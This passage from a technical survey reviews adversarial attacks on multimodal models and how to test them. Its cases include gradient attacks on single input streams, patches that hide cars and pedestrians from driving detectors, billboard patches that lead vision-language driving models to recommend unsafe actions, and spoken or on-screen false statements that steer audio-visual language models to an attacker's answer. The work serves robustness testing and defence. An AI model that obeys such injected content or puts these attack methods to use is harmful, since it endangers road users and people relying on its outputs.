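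Modality dropout trains a model with some inputs missing, so the model could stay accurate when the audio is silenced and still fail under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on the speech.

The same models lost much less on MOSEI, where they had to tell positive from negative clips using only face and voice. The attention model scored 64.9% with both streams, 62.1% with voice alone and 62.9% with the face alone. This small drop is probably not evidence of robustness. Scores of about 62.85% and 37.15%, which add up to 100%, recur across several designs and are probably what a model gets by always answering "positive" or always answering "negative". If so, the attention model with both streams was only about two points better than always giving the same answer, so its score could not fall much. Chumachenko and colleagues instead suggest that the ready-made features remain meaningful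 when the other stream is missing.

### Dependence on words in sentiment models

A model's dominant modality is the input stream its predictions depend on most. To find it, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, removed each stream in turn from the input to MISA, a sentiment model, on the MOSI dataset. Performance dropped sharply without the words, but removing the voice or the face caused no statistically significant drop.

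They then tested five models, disturbing only the language stream. For a random 30% of test clips, they either replaced the language features with zeros or added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They measured the F1 score and the correlation between predicted and true sentiment.

To remedy this, they included the same disturbances in training. In each batch, they disturbed the language features of 30% of the clips, using zeros for half of those and noise for the other half. The table shows results on MOSI before and after this change. The MISA row follows the paper's appendix because two rows in the paper's main table appear to be swapped.

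| Model | Clean F1, before → after | Points lost to zeros | Points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 82.4 → 81.4 | 11.5 → 11.7 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| BBFN | 83.1 → 83.3 | 10.6 → 7.3 | 8.6 → 0.2 |
| Self-MM | 85.6 → 84.7 | 11.7 → 9.7 | 8.4 → 0.6 |
| MMIM | 86.0 → 84.7 | 9.4 → 10.5 | 9.6 → 8.9 |
| MulT | 82.3 → 82.2 | 12.2 → 9.6 | 9.0 → 6.1 |

The losses look moderate because 70% of the clips were untouched. A loss of 12 points over the whole test set corresponds to roughly 40 points on the disturbed clips, though this conversion is approximate because F1 is not a simple average. A tester who disturbs only part of a test set should therefore report scores on the disturbed clips separately.

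Training helped much more against noise than against zeros, at least for BBFN and Self-MM. A model can learn to filter out noise because noisy features still contain some of the original information, but zeros leave it to rely on voice and face, which had contributed little in the MISA test. Hazarika and colleagues' conclusion that their training does not reduce accuracy on clean data is nearly right, but MMIM lost 1.3 points on MOSI and 1.7 on MOSEI.

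The tests of the retrained models used the same kinds of disturbance as their training, so BBFN's near-immunity to random noise does not show that it would resist a deliberate attack. The attacks by Yang and colleagues on MOSI are a closer test of that threat because they involved searching for harmful changes.

### When face, voice and words disagree

The dominant stream varies between models. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, assembled 1,500 clips from films and television. In a third of them only the face showed the true emotion, in another third only the voice did, and in the rest both did. Emotion-LLaMA, a language model trained to explain emotions, scored 12% lower when only the face showed the true emotion than when only the voice did.

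Emotion-LLaMA receives 256 video tokens but only one audio token. Han and colleagues trained versions with increasing numbers of copies of the audio token, which added no information. The model's preference for audio weakened as the copies increased, and with 256 copies it preferred video. If attention scores had stayed fixed, the extra tokens would have increased audio's share of attention, but the researchers retrained the model each time, so it could learn different scores. The number of tokens therefore affects which input dominates, but a tester cannot use it to predict which one will.

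One weakness of the benchmark is that Emotion-LLaMA also proposed some of the labels used to sort the clips. Three people checked every label, which reduces the risk of circularity.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMM*, found a different order in their tests of several multimodal language models. When streams disagreed, the models followed correct text most often, then correct audio, then correct video. The researchers used 2,000 clips from MOSI and 2,000 from a Chinese dataset, with separate labels for each stream. They measured each stream's contribution by its Shapley value, which averages the accuracy gained by adding the stream to every combination of the others. For video, $V$, with text $T$ and audio $A$, this is

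$$\phi_V = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[a(V) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[a(TV) - a(T)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[a(AV) - a(A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[a(TAV) - a(TA)\big]$$

where $a$ is the accuracy with the listed streams. Video supplied 33.3% of the total contribution when the streams agreed and 20.8% when at least one conflicted with the true label. This measure has an advantage over removing one stream at a time. If face and voice carry the same evidence, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant.

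People often smile while saying something sad, so a defence that rejects every recording in which face and voice disagree would also reject recordings that nobody has attacked. Disagreement can even be useful evidence. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conflict between streams degraded a generative model's performance but could improve that of a classifier using the same emotion features.

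### Finding the weakest stream when units differ

A tester also needs to know which stream an attacker would choose. Equal limits on changes are hard to define when one stream contains word features and another contains sound measurements. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (VARMAT) limits each change to a share of the stream's own size, then estimates how much a small change to each stream could raise the loss.

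Let $x_m$ be the features of stream $m$ and $g_m$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The size of either, written with double bars, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacker's change $\delta_m$ must satisfy

$$\|\delta_m\| \le w_m\,\lambda\,\|x_m\|, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

where $\lambda$ is the attack strength and $w_m$ is the share of the budget that goes to stream $m$. For small changes, the loss rises by approximately

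$$\Delta L \approx \sum_m g_m \cdot \delta_m$$

Each term is largest when the change points in the direction of the gradient and uses its whole budget:

$$\delta_m = w_m\,\lambda\,\|x_m\|\,\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|}$$

Putting this into the previous formula gives

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\,\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$$

The vulnerability score of a stream is therefore $\|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|$, its gradient size times its feature size. Changing the unit of measurement does not affect the score. For example, recording the voice features in a unit a thousand times smaller makes the numbers a thousand times larger and the gradient a thousand times smaller. But adding a constant to every feature changes the feature size without changing the gradient, so two teams must agree on how they centre their data to compare scores.

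Take three invented streams and an attack strength of 0.1:

| Stream | Gradient size | Feature size | Score | Estimated rise in loss if this stream gets the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Voice | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Face | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.1 |

The text is the stream most vulnerable to attack, although the voice has the largest gradient and the face has the largest features. Splitting the attack budget equally among the three streams would raise the loss by about 0.33. Splitting it in proportion to their vulnerability scores (60% to text, 30% to voice and 10% to the face) would raise the loss by 0.46.

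By this estimate, the attacker should put the whole budget into text. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and pushing one stream further may bring diminishing returns. VARMAT's attack therefore spreads the budget using an adjustable setting called a temperature. At the paper's setting of 0.5, the shares in the example become 52%, 29% and 19%.

Many threat models give each stream a fixed limit, leaving no budget to divide. The tester can still rank the streams the same way by replacing $\lambda\|x_m\|$ with each stream's actual limit. If $\epsilon$ limits the largest change to any value, the estimated rise is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values.

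A stream with a small gradient may still be vulnerable, because a defence can hide harmful directions from the gradient. It is best to use the score to decide which stream to examine first, and then run a full attack on each stream.

Such attacks can also rank the streams differently from removal tests. When the researchers ran PGD on one stream at a time in HighMMT, a fusion model that handles many kinds of data, video was the most vulnerable stream, whereas the sentiment models that Hazarika and colleagues studied depended heavily on words. The models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but there is good reason to expect it. Removal measures how much useful evidence a stream supplies, while an attack measures how far a change in that stream can shift the model's output. A stream that adds little to clean accuracy may therefore still cause errors when attacked.

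### VARMAT's training penalty

VARMAT combines adversarial training with a penalty on the gradients of all streams:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \beta \sum_m \|g_m\|$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers added this penalty to four fast forms of adversarial training, which make each attacked example in a single gradient step.

The researchers deliberately left feature size out of the penalty because a model can lower the full vulnerability score by shrinking its features towards zero. The attack budget is a share of feature size, so shrinking the features also shrinks the attack without making the model safer. When the researchers penalised the full score, one model kept 75.8% accuracy under a strong attack on its features but only 7.2% under an attack on its inputs.

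The paper highlights gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points, each the largest on its dataset at an attack strength of 0.5. The task in UR-FUNNY is to detect whether a speaker is being humorous, and AVMNIST pairs images of digits with spoken digits. The table gives the share of all test items that the model classified correctly both before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Attack | Without penalty | With penalty | Gain |
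|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | PGD, equal budgets | 55.76% | 68.49% | 12.73 |
| UR-FUNNY | PGD, budget divided by vulnerability | 35.82% | 58.03% | 22.21 |
| AVMNIST | Single step, budget divided by vulnerability | 1.55% | 12.74% | 11.19 |

Typical gains were smaller. On MOSEI, the other three forms of training added 3.7 to 4.8 points under the same PGD attack. The AVMNIST model was still weak after its gain, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%.

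All these attacks changed encoded features, which an attacker may be unable to reach directly. The tests could therefore overstate the danger, as with the feature-level attacks on recommender systems. They could also miss attacks that exploit the encoder.

In one additional test on MOSEI, the researchers attacked the inputs themselves, at a strength of 0.1. The four models with the penalty kept between 9.6% and 53.7% accuracy, and the form of training that produced the 12.73-point gain scored lowest. The attack could push values outside their natural range, so it was harsher than a real one. The researchers give no matching results without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain carries over to attacks on inputs.

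### Attacks on sound and vision together

Few studies have tested direct attacks on audiovisual emotion recognition, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks. In *USURP*, Low, Phan and colleagues (2023) attacked multimodal emotion models directly and found that changes to any single stream could easily fool standard models. They also designed universal perturbations, which an attacker prepares once and applies to many clips, and reported high success rates and better transfer between models.

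Voice-only models are vulnerable too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) describes an earlier attack that raised one model's error rate from 16% to 48% and another's from 15% to 42.5%. Neither model used facial input, so these results do not show how combining voice and face affects robustness.

Tian and Xu (2021) studied event recognition in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* Their model takes a sound clip and one video frame, concatenates their features, and classifies the event. They used a set of music videos covering 11 instruments and Kinetics-Sounds, which has 27 human activities such as chopping wood and tap dancing. The table compares their fusion model under PGD with single-stream models on clean data.

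| Model and condition | Music videos | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both streams, clean | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Both streams, sound attacked | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Both streams, picture attacked | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Both streams, both attacked | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Picture only, clean | 81.7% | 66.1% |
| Sound only, clean | 59.6% | 36.0% |

When only the sound was attacked, the fusion model scored 13.5%, while a separate model could reach 81.7% from the clean picture alone. Ignoring the attacked sound would have been far better than combining it with the picture.

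The comparison is less clear when an attacker alters all of a model's inputs. Under a weaker, single-step attack, the fusion model scored 15.4% on the music videos, compared with 11.5% for the picture-only model and 0% for the sound-only model. The test set had only 104 videos, so the fusion model led the picture-only model by four videos. On Kinetics-Sounds, with 3,103 test clips, the fusion model scored 8.1% and the picture-only model 18.7%. The larger test suggests that fusion can make a joint attack more damaging, and neither test supports a general claim that fusion protects against such attacks.

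Tian and Xu also found that concatenating features withstood the single-step joint attack better than adding them, with 15.4% accuracy compared with 3.9%. They suggest that more interaction between streams weakens a model. The test used the same 104 videos, so the difference amounts to 12 videos, and a stronger attack might remove it.

A defence can score well under attack because the model largely ignores the attacked stream. PCL, an existing defence that groups the features of each class tightly, scored 83.7% on clean music videos and 81.7% when the sound was attacked. The attack had little effect because the model mostly used the picture.

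To penalise such shortcuts, Tian and Xu add clean accuracy to the average accuracy under the three attacks, then subtract the same sum for the undefended model. This metric does not fully solve the problem, because a model with no sound input still scores a 4.6-point improvement on Kinetics-Sounds. Testers should look at each condition separately.

Tian and Xu's defence trains sound and picture features to differ from each other, and rebuilds suspicious features from a bank of clean ones. On the music videos, it raised accuracy under the joint attack from 15.4% to 42.3%, and clean accuracy from 88.5% to 90.4%. The joint attack was the single-step version, so these results do not show how the defence would perform against a strong adaptive attack.

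Testers can also compare multi-input emotion recognition models with single-stream ones, using the face-only and voice-only recordings in RAVDESS. The percentages from event recognition do not apply here, because an instrument is visible in a single frame while an expression develops over several seconds. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) proposes one attack that exploits the similarity between consecutive parts of a clip and another that makes sound and picture disagree. Both ideas suit emotion clips, although the experiments again used Kinetics-Sounds.

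### Misleading speech and on-screen words

Newer audiovisual models can process speech and read text, so an attacker can state a wrong answer in the input. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested such attacks without using any model's parameters. They added a false statement as synthetic speech, as words on the video or as text in the prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

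The visual and audio questions in the table come from MMA-Bench, which asks about objects and sounds. WorldSense has multiple-choice questions about longer scenes.

| Model and questions | Text prompt | On-screen words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, visual | 59% | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 72% | 46% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, WorldSense | 77% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, visual | 1% | 3% | 1% |
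| Gemini 3.7 Flash, audio | 3% | 12% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, WorldSense | 54% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, audio | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, WorldSense | 47% | 41% | 32% |

The most effective attack channel varied with the model and the question. Qwen was most vulnerable to text prompts, and Gemini 3.7 Flash to on-screen words. Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to on-screen words on MMA-Bench and to text prompts on WorldSense. Testing only one channel can therefore miss the one to which a model is most vulnerable.

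The two Gemini models look almost immune on the visual questions and clearly vulnerable on WorldSense, but the false speech named an object on MMA-Bench and gave a complete answer option on WorldSense. Even without an attack, models chose the attacker's option on 10–18% of WorldSense questions, so the attack does not account for all of each success rate.

When speech and on-screen words gave the same false answer, the attack on Qwen succeeded on 83% of visual questions, a higher rate than with either alone. When the two gave different answers, Qwen followed the on-screen words 58% of the time and the speech 21% of the time.

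Even at a low volume, where listeners failed to notice the speech in 77% of ratings, Qwen's rate of choosing the attacker's answer on WorldSense rose from 18.3% to 21.9%. At a volume where everyone noticed it, the rate was 54.7%. Random noise and unrelated speech had little effect, so the attack depended mostly on the meaning of the words.

None of these questions tested emotion recognition. A language model that labels emotions might well follow a voice saying "the speaker is calm" added to an angry clip. A small RAVDESS classifier that has never learned what words mean would probably treat the same voice as noise. The spoken attacks hardly affected PandaGPT, an older model that understands speech poorly, and Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to that limitation rather than to robustness. Testers should check that a model can understand the added words before counting its resistance as a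 strength.

Training on clips with misleading speech helped only a little. It reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen from 60.6% to 52.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 24.1% to 28.1%, still far below the 48.6% that the retrained model scored on clean clips.

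## Testing driving perception

The evidence from a camera and a laser scanner on the same car overlaps more than the evidence from a face and a voice. Both sensors detect a pedestrian ahead, and the laser measures the pedestrian's distance directly, regardless of any pattern on the road in between. A second input should therefore be most likely to protect a model in driving perception.

A test of a driving model can measure wrong detections, such as missing a pedestrian, or wrong actions, such as accelerating towards one. Either error can occur without the other. A car that misses a van parked on the other side of the road will probably drive as it would have if it had detected the van, and a model that correctly describes a barrier may still recommend steering into it.

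### Camera-only patches on six detectors

A 3D object detector draws a box around each nearby object, such as a car or pedestrian, and gives the box a detection score from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence. Cheng and colleagues attacked six detectors that combine images from six cameras with data from a laser scanner on the roof, and tested them on driving recordings from the public nuScenes dataset. The attacker knew the model's parameters, could record the scene in advance and could add one patch to it, but could not change the laser data.

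These detectors get most of their accuracy from the laser. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model detects more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. In published results on nuScenes, the detector BEVFusion-PKU reached an mAP of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with the laser alone and 0.227 with the cameras alone. A removal test would therefore rank the camera as the less important input.

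In one attack, the patch covered about a ninth of the rear of a car driving ahead. In another, it lay on the road seven metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light and was meant to hide everything nearby.

| Model | Score of the car ahead: clean → patch on it | mAP at the traffic light: clean → patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
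| UVTR | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 → 0.095 | 0.519 → 0.514 |

The patch on the car worked against every model. Across the six fusion models, the car's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while the mAP for other objects stayed at about 0.95. The researchers counted a detection only if its score was at least 0.3, so the patched car would usually have gone undetected, though not necessarily in every frame. The laser data still contained the car's full shape, which helped some models a little, but TransFusion's score fell by 89%, almost as much as the camera-only model's 90%.

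The patch on the road barely affected four fusion models, but the two BEVFusion models lost much of their accuracy. The paper's headline result, a fall from 0.824 to 0.353, applies only to BEVFusion-PKU. That model's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242.

With the patch in place, BEVFusion-PKU did worse than the camera-only model in the same scene. It would probably have done better without cameras, since removing them lowers its score by only 0.03 in the published results. That comparison is rough because Cheng and colleagues did not test a laser-only version at the traffic light, but it matches what Yang and colleagues found with kitchen videos, where models trained without the attacked stream did far better than models that fused it.

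Each attack used a single driving clip. The researchers prepared the patch on the first half of the frames and tested it on the second half. Cars and people came and went, but at the traffic light the background stayed the same. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has scouted one place or one vehicle, and the exact figures could differ considerably elsewhere.

### Global and object sensitivity

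Cheng and colleagues explain the split by where in the picture a change can do harm. For each model they computed a map, $M$, with values near 1 in areas where altered pixels lower the detection scores most and near 0 where they hardly matter. They call a model object-sensitive if, on average over ten scenes,

$$\overline{M}_{\text{objects}} > 3\,\overline{M}_{\text{background}}$$

and globally sensitive otherwise. The factor of 3 is their choice. By this rule, the two BEVFusion models are globally sensitive, and the other four fusion models and BEVFormer are object-sensitive. The road test bears the rule out, because only the globally sensitive models lost accuracy to a patch that touched no object.

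The researchers attribute the difference to the image encoder. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, whose attention lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. The object-sensitive models they checked use ResNet, a convolutional network with small filters, so the effect of a change on the road tends to stay near the road.

The two BEVFusion models also fuse their inputs similarly, projecting camera and laser features onto a view from above before joining them, so the fusion method might be the cause instead of the encoder. To check, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet encoder, and its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This is good evidence for their explanation, though it comes from one model and compares maps of sensitive areas rather than accuracy under attack.

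They recommend ResNet as the safer choice. Using it would limit where an attacker can place an effective patch, but it would not protect a vehicle that carries one.

### Distance and the physical test

The road patch works only at short range. Cheng and colleagues found that a larger patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59–71% at distances of 7 to 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and less than 1% at 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers nine metres in about two-thirds of a second, and it has usually had time to detect the people ahead before it gets that close. The danger is greater for a car about to pull away from a junction. Patches on vehicles work from farther away. In a simulator, a patch measuring 1 by 1 metre cut a car's score from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 metres, but one measuring 0.5 by 0.5 metres cut it only to 0.626.

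For the physical test, the researchers laid a printed patch on a closed road and used a phone on a tripod to photograph three volunteers. They replaced the front camera's view with these photographs in 30 recorded frames from nuScenes, and kept the other five camera views and the laser data. The volunteers stood roughly where pedestrians had stood in the original recording, so that the photographs would agree with the laser data.

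The pedestrians' average score was 0.673 in the original frames, 0.672 in the new photographs without the patch and 0.217 with it. The first two figures are so close that the substitution itself probably did not affect the scores. The test therefore shows that the patch still works when printed and photographed in daylight with an ordinary camera.

The experiment does not show how a car would behave. No laser scanner measured the volunteers or the patch, nothing moved, and no planning software controlled the brakes. A real scanner would also have kept measuring as the car approached. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a complete vehicle. They also point out that Apollo and Autoware, two publicly available driving systems, fuse finished predictions instead of features, so the results do not apply directly to those systems.

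### Why laser data did not protect an earlier model

A model that relies mainly on its laser can still be fooled by changes to its camera image. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Sensor Adversarial Traits* with AVOD, a detector trained on KITTI, a widely used set of real driving recordings. By altering only the image, they made AVOD miss 94% of 10,920 vehicles and 97% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists that it had previously detected. Their attempts to make it report nonexistent vehicles succeeded 89% of the time. The attack searched for the smallest change that worked, with no fixed limit on its size, so these rates are not comparable with rates at a limit such as 8/255.

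To find out which sensor AVOD relied on, the researchers paired the image from one scene with the laser data from another, in 360,000 combinations. AVOD still identified 91% of the objects correctly when scored against the laser data. Swapping the image therefore had little effect, but small changes to the original image could make AVOD miss a car.

These results are compatible because the wrong pictures were not chosen for their effect on the fused features. A small fusion weight on the camera protects against most errors, but an attacker can compensate by finding a change that moves the camera features further in a harmful direction. Park and colleagues describe the image as the model's weak point.

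The laser did make it harder to invent an object, which took a median distortion of over 1.3 per pixel, compared with about 0.28 for hiding one. The researchers also assumed that the car would discard any reported object with no laser points inside it, so their false vehicles could appear only where the laser had hit something. No equally simple check can detect a hidden object, because laser points outside any reported object are normal and mostly come from the road, walls and trees.

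Park and colleagues also tested a single patch meant for use on any vehicle. It hid 64% of vehicles, while a patch of random noise in the same place hid none. This control is worth copying because it shows that the patch didn't work merely by covering part of the car.

Several defences helped to a limited extent. Training on images with simulated fog, snow and other distortions reduced the success rate only from 94% to 92% for attacks that hid vehicles and from 89% to 85% for attacks that created false detections of them. A loss function and fusion layer designed to tolerate noise in one sensor reduced the rates to 80% and 39%, but lost some accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial training, the subject of the next section, reduced them to 63% and 51%.

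The laser sensor is not a secure backup either if the attacker can reach it. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a laser-only attack that compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used cameras, and a single physical object that misled camera, laser and radar together. In another study it covers, delaying the laser data by one frame reduced a detector's mAP by 88.5%, although every measurement in the delayed data was genuine. A threat model that limits only changes to pixels and laser points does not cover this attack, so it should also specify how far out of sync the sensors may be.

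### How freespace detection uses depth

SNE-RoadSeg, a freespace detector by Fan and colleagues, takes a colour image and a depth image. It converts the depth values into surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, and gives its network these normals instead of the depth values. A flat road has nearly the same normal everywhere, so it stands out from kerbs, walls and cars.

The conversion compares each pixel's neighbours. If $Z(x,y)$ is the depth at a pixel, Fan and colleagues compute

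$$g_x = \frac{1}{Z(x-1,y)} - \frac{1}{Z(x+1,y)}, \qquad g_y = \frac{1}{Z(x,y-1)} - \frac{1}{Z(x,y+1)}$$

and set the horizontal and vertical parts of the normal to $n_x = f_x g_x$ and $n_y = f_y g_y$, where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels. The third part, which points along the camera's line of sight, depends on how far the pixel lies from each of its neighbours in space.

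Altering one depth value therefore changes $g_x$ for the pixels to its left and right and $g_y$ for those above and below. It also affects the third component of the normal at its own pixel and at any pixel that uses it as a neighbour. If the calculation uses all eight surrounding pixels, one altered value can change nine normals.

The effect can be large. Take a camera 1.65 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 700 pixels. For a road pixel, $n_x$ is 0 and $n_y$ is −2/1.65, or about −1.21. An attacker now changes one depth value from 10 metres to 9.9. The horizontal part for the pixels on either side becomes

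$$n_x = \pm 700\left(\frac{1}{9.9} - \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx \pm 0.71$$

Leaving the third part aside, these two normals tilt in opposite directions by about 30 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.71/1.21. By moving one point ten centimetres, the attacker has made two patches of flat road seem to slope steeply.

At 30 metres, the same ten centimetres would tilt the normals by less than 4 degrees. A depth budget stated in metres therefore gives an attacker much more power close to the car than far from it. A tester can avoid this by limiting the change in $1/Z$ instead, or by reporting results separately for near and far pixels.

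This calculation covers only the network's input. Real depth images contain stray errors, so the network may have learned to ignore an isolated tilted normal, and only an attack on the whole model can show how much such a normal matters. But the fusion step offers no obvious protection. SNE-RoadSeg adds colour and normal features at several levels of detail, without checking whether they agree, and passes all the sums to the layers that draw the final map. An altered depth image can therefore affect both the coarse outline of the road and its edges.

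The conversion from depth to normals also accepts disparity images, which a car can compute from two cameras. Depth is then not independent of colour, and a printed pattern on the road might alter both. Fan and colleagues kept the conversion, with a refined formula, in a faster successor called SNE-RoadSeg+. It scores slightly higher on the KITTI road benchmark (97.5% against 96.8%), but that benchmark measures accuracy only on clean images.

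### Attacks on freespace detectors

An indoor study offers some direct evidence on freespace attacks. An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models*, drove a robot through university buildings and trained three models to mark the free floor in its camera images. They attacked the images with PGD at a budget of 0.01. The robot also had a laser, but they used it only to help label the data, so the study offers no direct evidence on fusion.

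They measured intersection over union (IoU). For drivable space, this is the number of pixels correctly marked drivable, divided by the number that are drivable, marked drivable or both. Under attack, the mean IoU of SegFormer, the best model, fell from 0.881 to 0.787, and the other two models fell from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.74. Adversarial training brought SegFormer back to 0.835. Adding a penalty for differences between the network's internal features on clean and attacked images brought it to 0.865.

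These losses look smaller than those of the object detectors, but IoU is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an image has 100,000 drivable pixels. If an attack makes the model mark 5,000 pixels of a pedestrian and a wall as drivable, the IoU is 100,000/105,000, or 95.2%. If it makes the model mark 5,000 pixels of open road as blocked, the IoU is 95,000/100,000, or 95.0%. The first error could cause a collision, while the second could cause an unnecessary stop. An and colleagues observed both kinds of error, with walls and obstacles marked as free space in some images and free space marked as obstacles in others. A test should count the two kinds separately and give most weight to pixels in the car's path.

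None of the three models received depth, so the study cannot show whether depth would have limited the damage. There is even less evidence for outdoor models that combine colour and depth. *Safety in Embodied AI* includes 3D detectors and a vision-language model in its table of attacks on cross-modal perception, but no freespace detector. The certified results on KITTI Road that come later do not measure what a real attack achieves. A basic test of SNE-RoadSeg would run PGD on the colour image, on the depth image before its conversion to normals, and on both together.

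### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. It can describe a scene and recommend an action, so a tester can directly compare the description with the recommendation. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, made this comparison for Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in CARLA, an open driving simulator. All three models used a single forward-facing camera. The attacker could query a model but did not know its parameters.

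In one scene, a car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crossed, and the patch was on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove on a highway at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch was on a billboard. The attack aimed to make the model recommend accelerating at the crosswalk and turning right, into the barrier, on the highway. The success rate is the share of video frames in which the model recommended the targeted action. Without a patch, the models gave inappropriate recommendations in 4–6% of frames.

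| Model | Pedestrian mentioned: clean → patch | Unsafe action at crosswalk | Barrier mentioned: clean → patch | Unsafe action on highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% → 21.2% | 73.1% | 88.5% → 47.9% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 89.7% → 34.8% | 71.8% | 91.2% → 58.3% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 94.6% → 48.2% | 68.4% | 87.4% → 52.1% | 81.7% |

Missed detections could explain all of Dolphins' unsafe recommendations at the crosswalk, because its descriptions omitted the pedestrian in 79% of frames. They cannot explain all the unsafe recommendations on the highway. LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of frames and recommended turning into it in 81.7%. These add up to 133.8%, so if both percentages cover the same frames, LeapVAD must have done both in at least 33.8% of them. The same calculation gives at least 34% for OmniDrive and 27% for Dolphins. A defence that only restored detection would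 not prevent these failures.

The detection figures should be read with some caution because they come from a keyword search. The word "crossing" counted as a detected pedestrian, so a description of an empty crossing could count as a detection. The unsafe actions are only recommendations. The researchers do not report how often the simulated car hit anything, and a real car might have emergency braking that overrides the model.

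Average success rates can also hide weaknesses at the most critical distances. The attack had its lowest overall success rate against OmniDrive, at 73.5% across both scenes, but OmniDrive was the most vulnerable model at 10 to 25 metres, where a driver has to decide whether to brake. In that range, the attack succeeded in 82–91% of crosswalk frames.

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that waiting for several frames to agree would not help, because the unsafe recommendations lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, at two frames a second. However, the highway figures are not quite consistent. The billboard is visible over 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That allows about seven frames, fewer than LeapVAD's average run of 7.8. Unless the car slowed down, either the speed or the sampling rate must have differed from the description. Unsafe recommendations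 that lasted for fewer frames would still be a problem, but the figure needs to be checked before it is used to design a filter.

Fusion had little chance to help in these tests because the text that accompanies the picture only asks for a driving decision. Much like the question in VQA, it contains no independent evidence about the scene. The researchers left out models with a laser scanner to keep the comparison fair, so their results do not show whether a scanner would protect a language-based driving model.

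### Patches made for one model and used on another

An attacker at the roadside rarely knows which model a passing car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made a patch for each of the same three models and tested it on the other two, in the same two scenes. The table shows the success rates for the crosswalk scene.

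| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, transferred patches succeeded in 62–74% of frames. A single patch made for all three models succeeded in 64–70%. Combining several models' predictions reduced the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, so running different models together gave limited protection when they all used the same camera.

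The paper's headline transfer rate of 73–91% is meant to be a ratio: a patch's success rate on a new model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, that gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead. The raw success rates are safer to use.

The LeapVAD patch succeeded more often on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, which weakens the researchers' argument that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use image encoders based on CLIP. The three models differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot identify why some patches transfer better than others.

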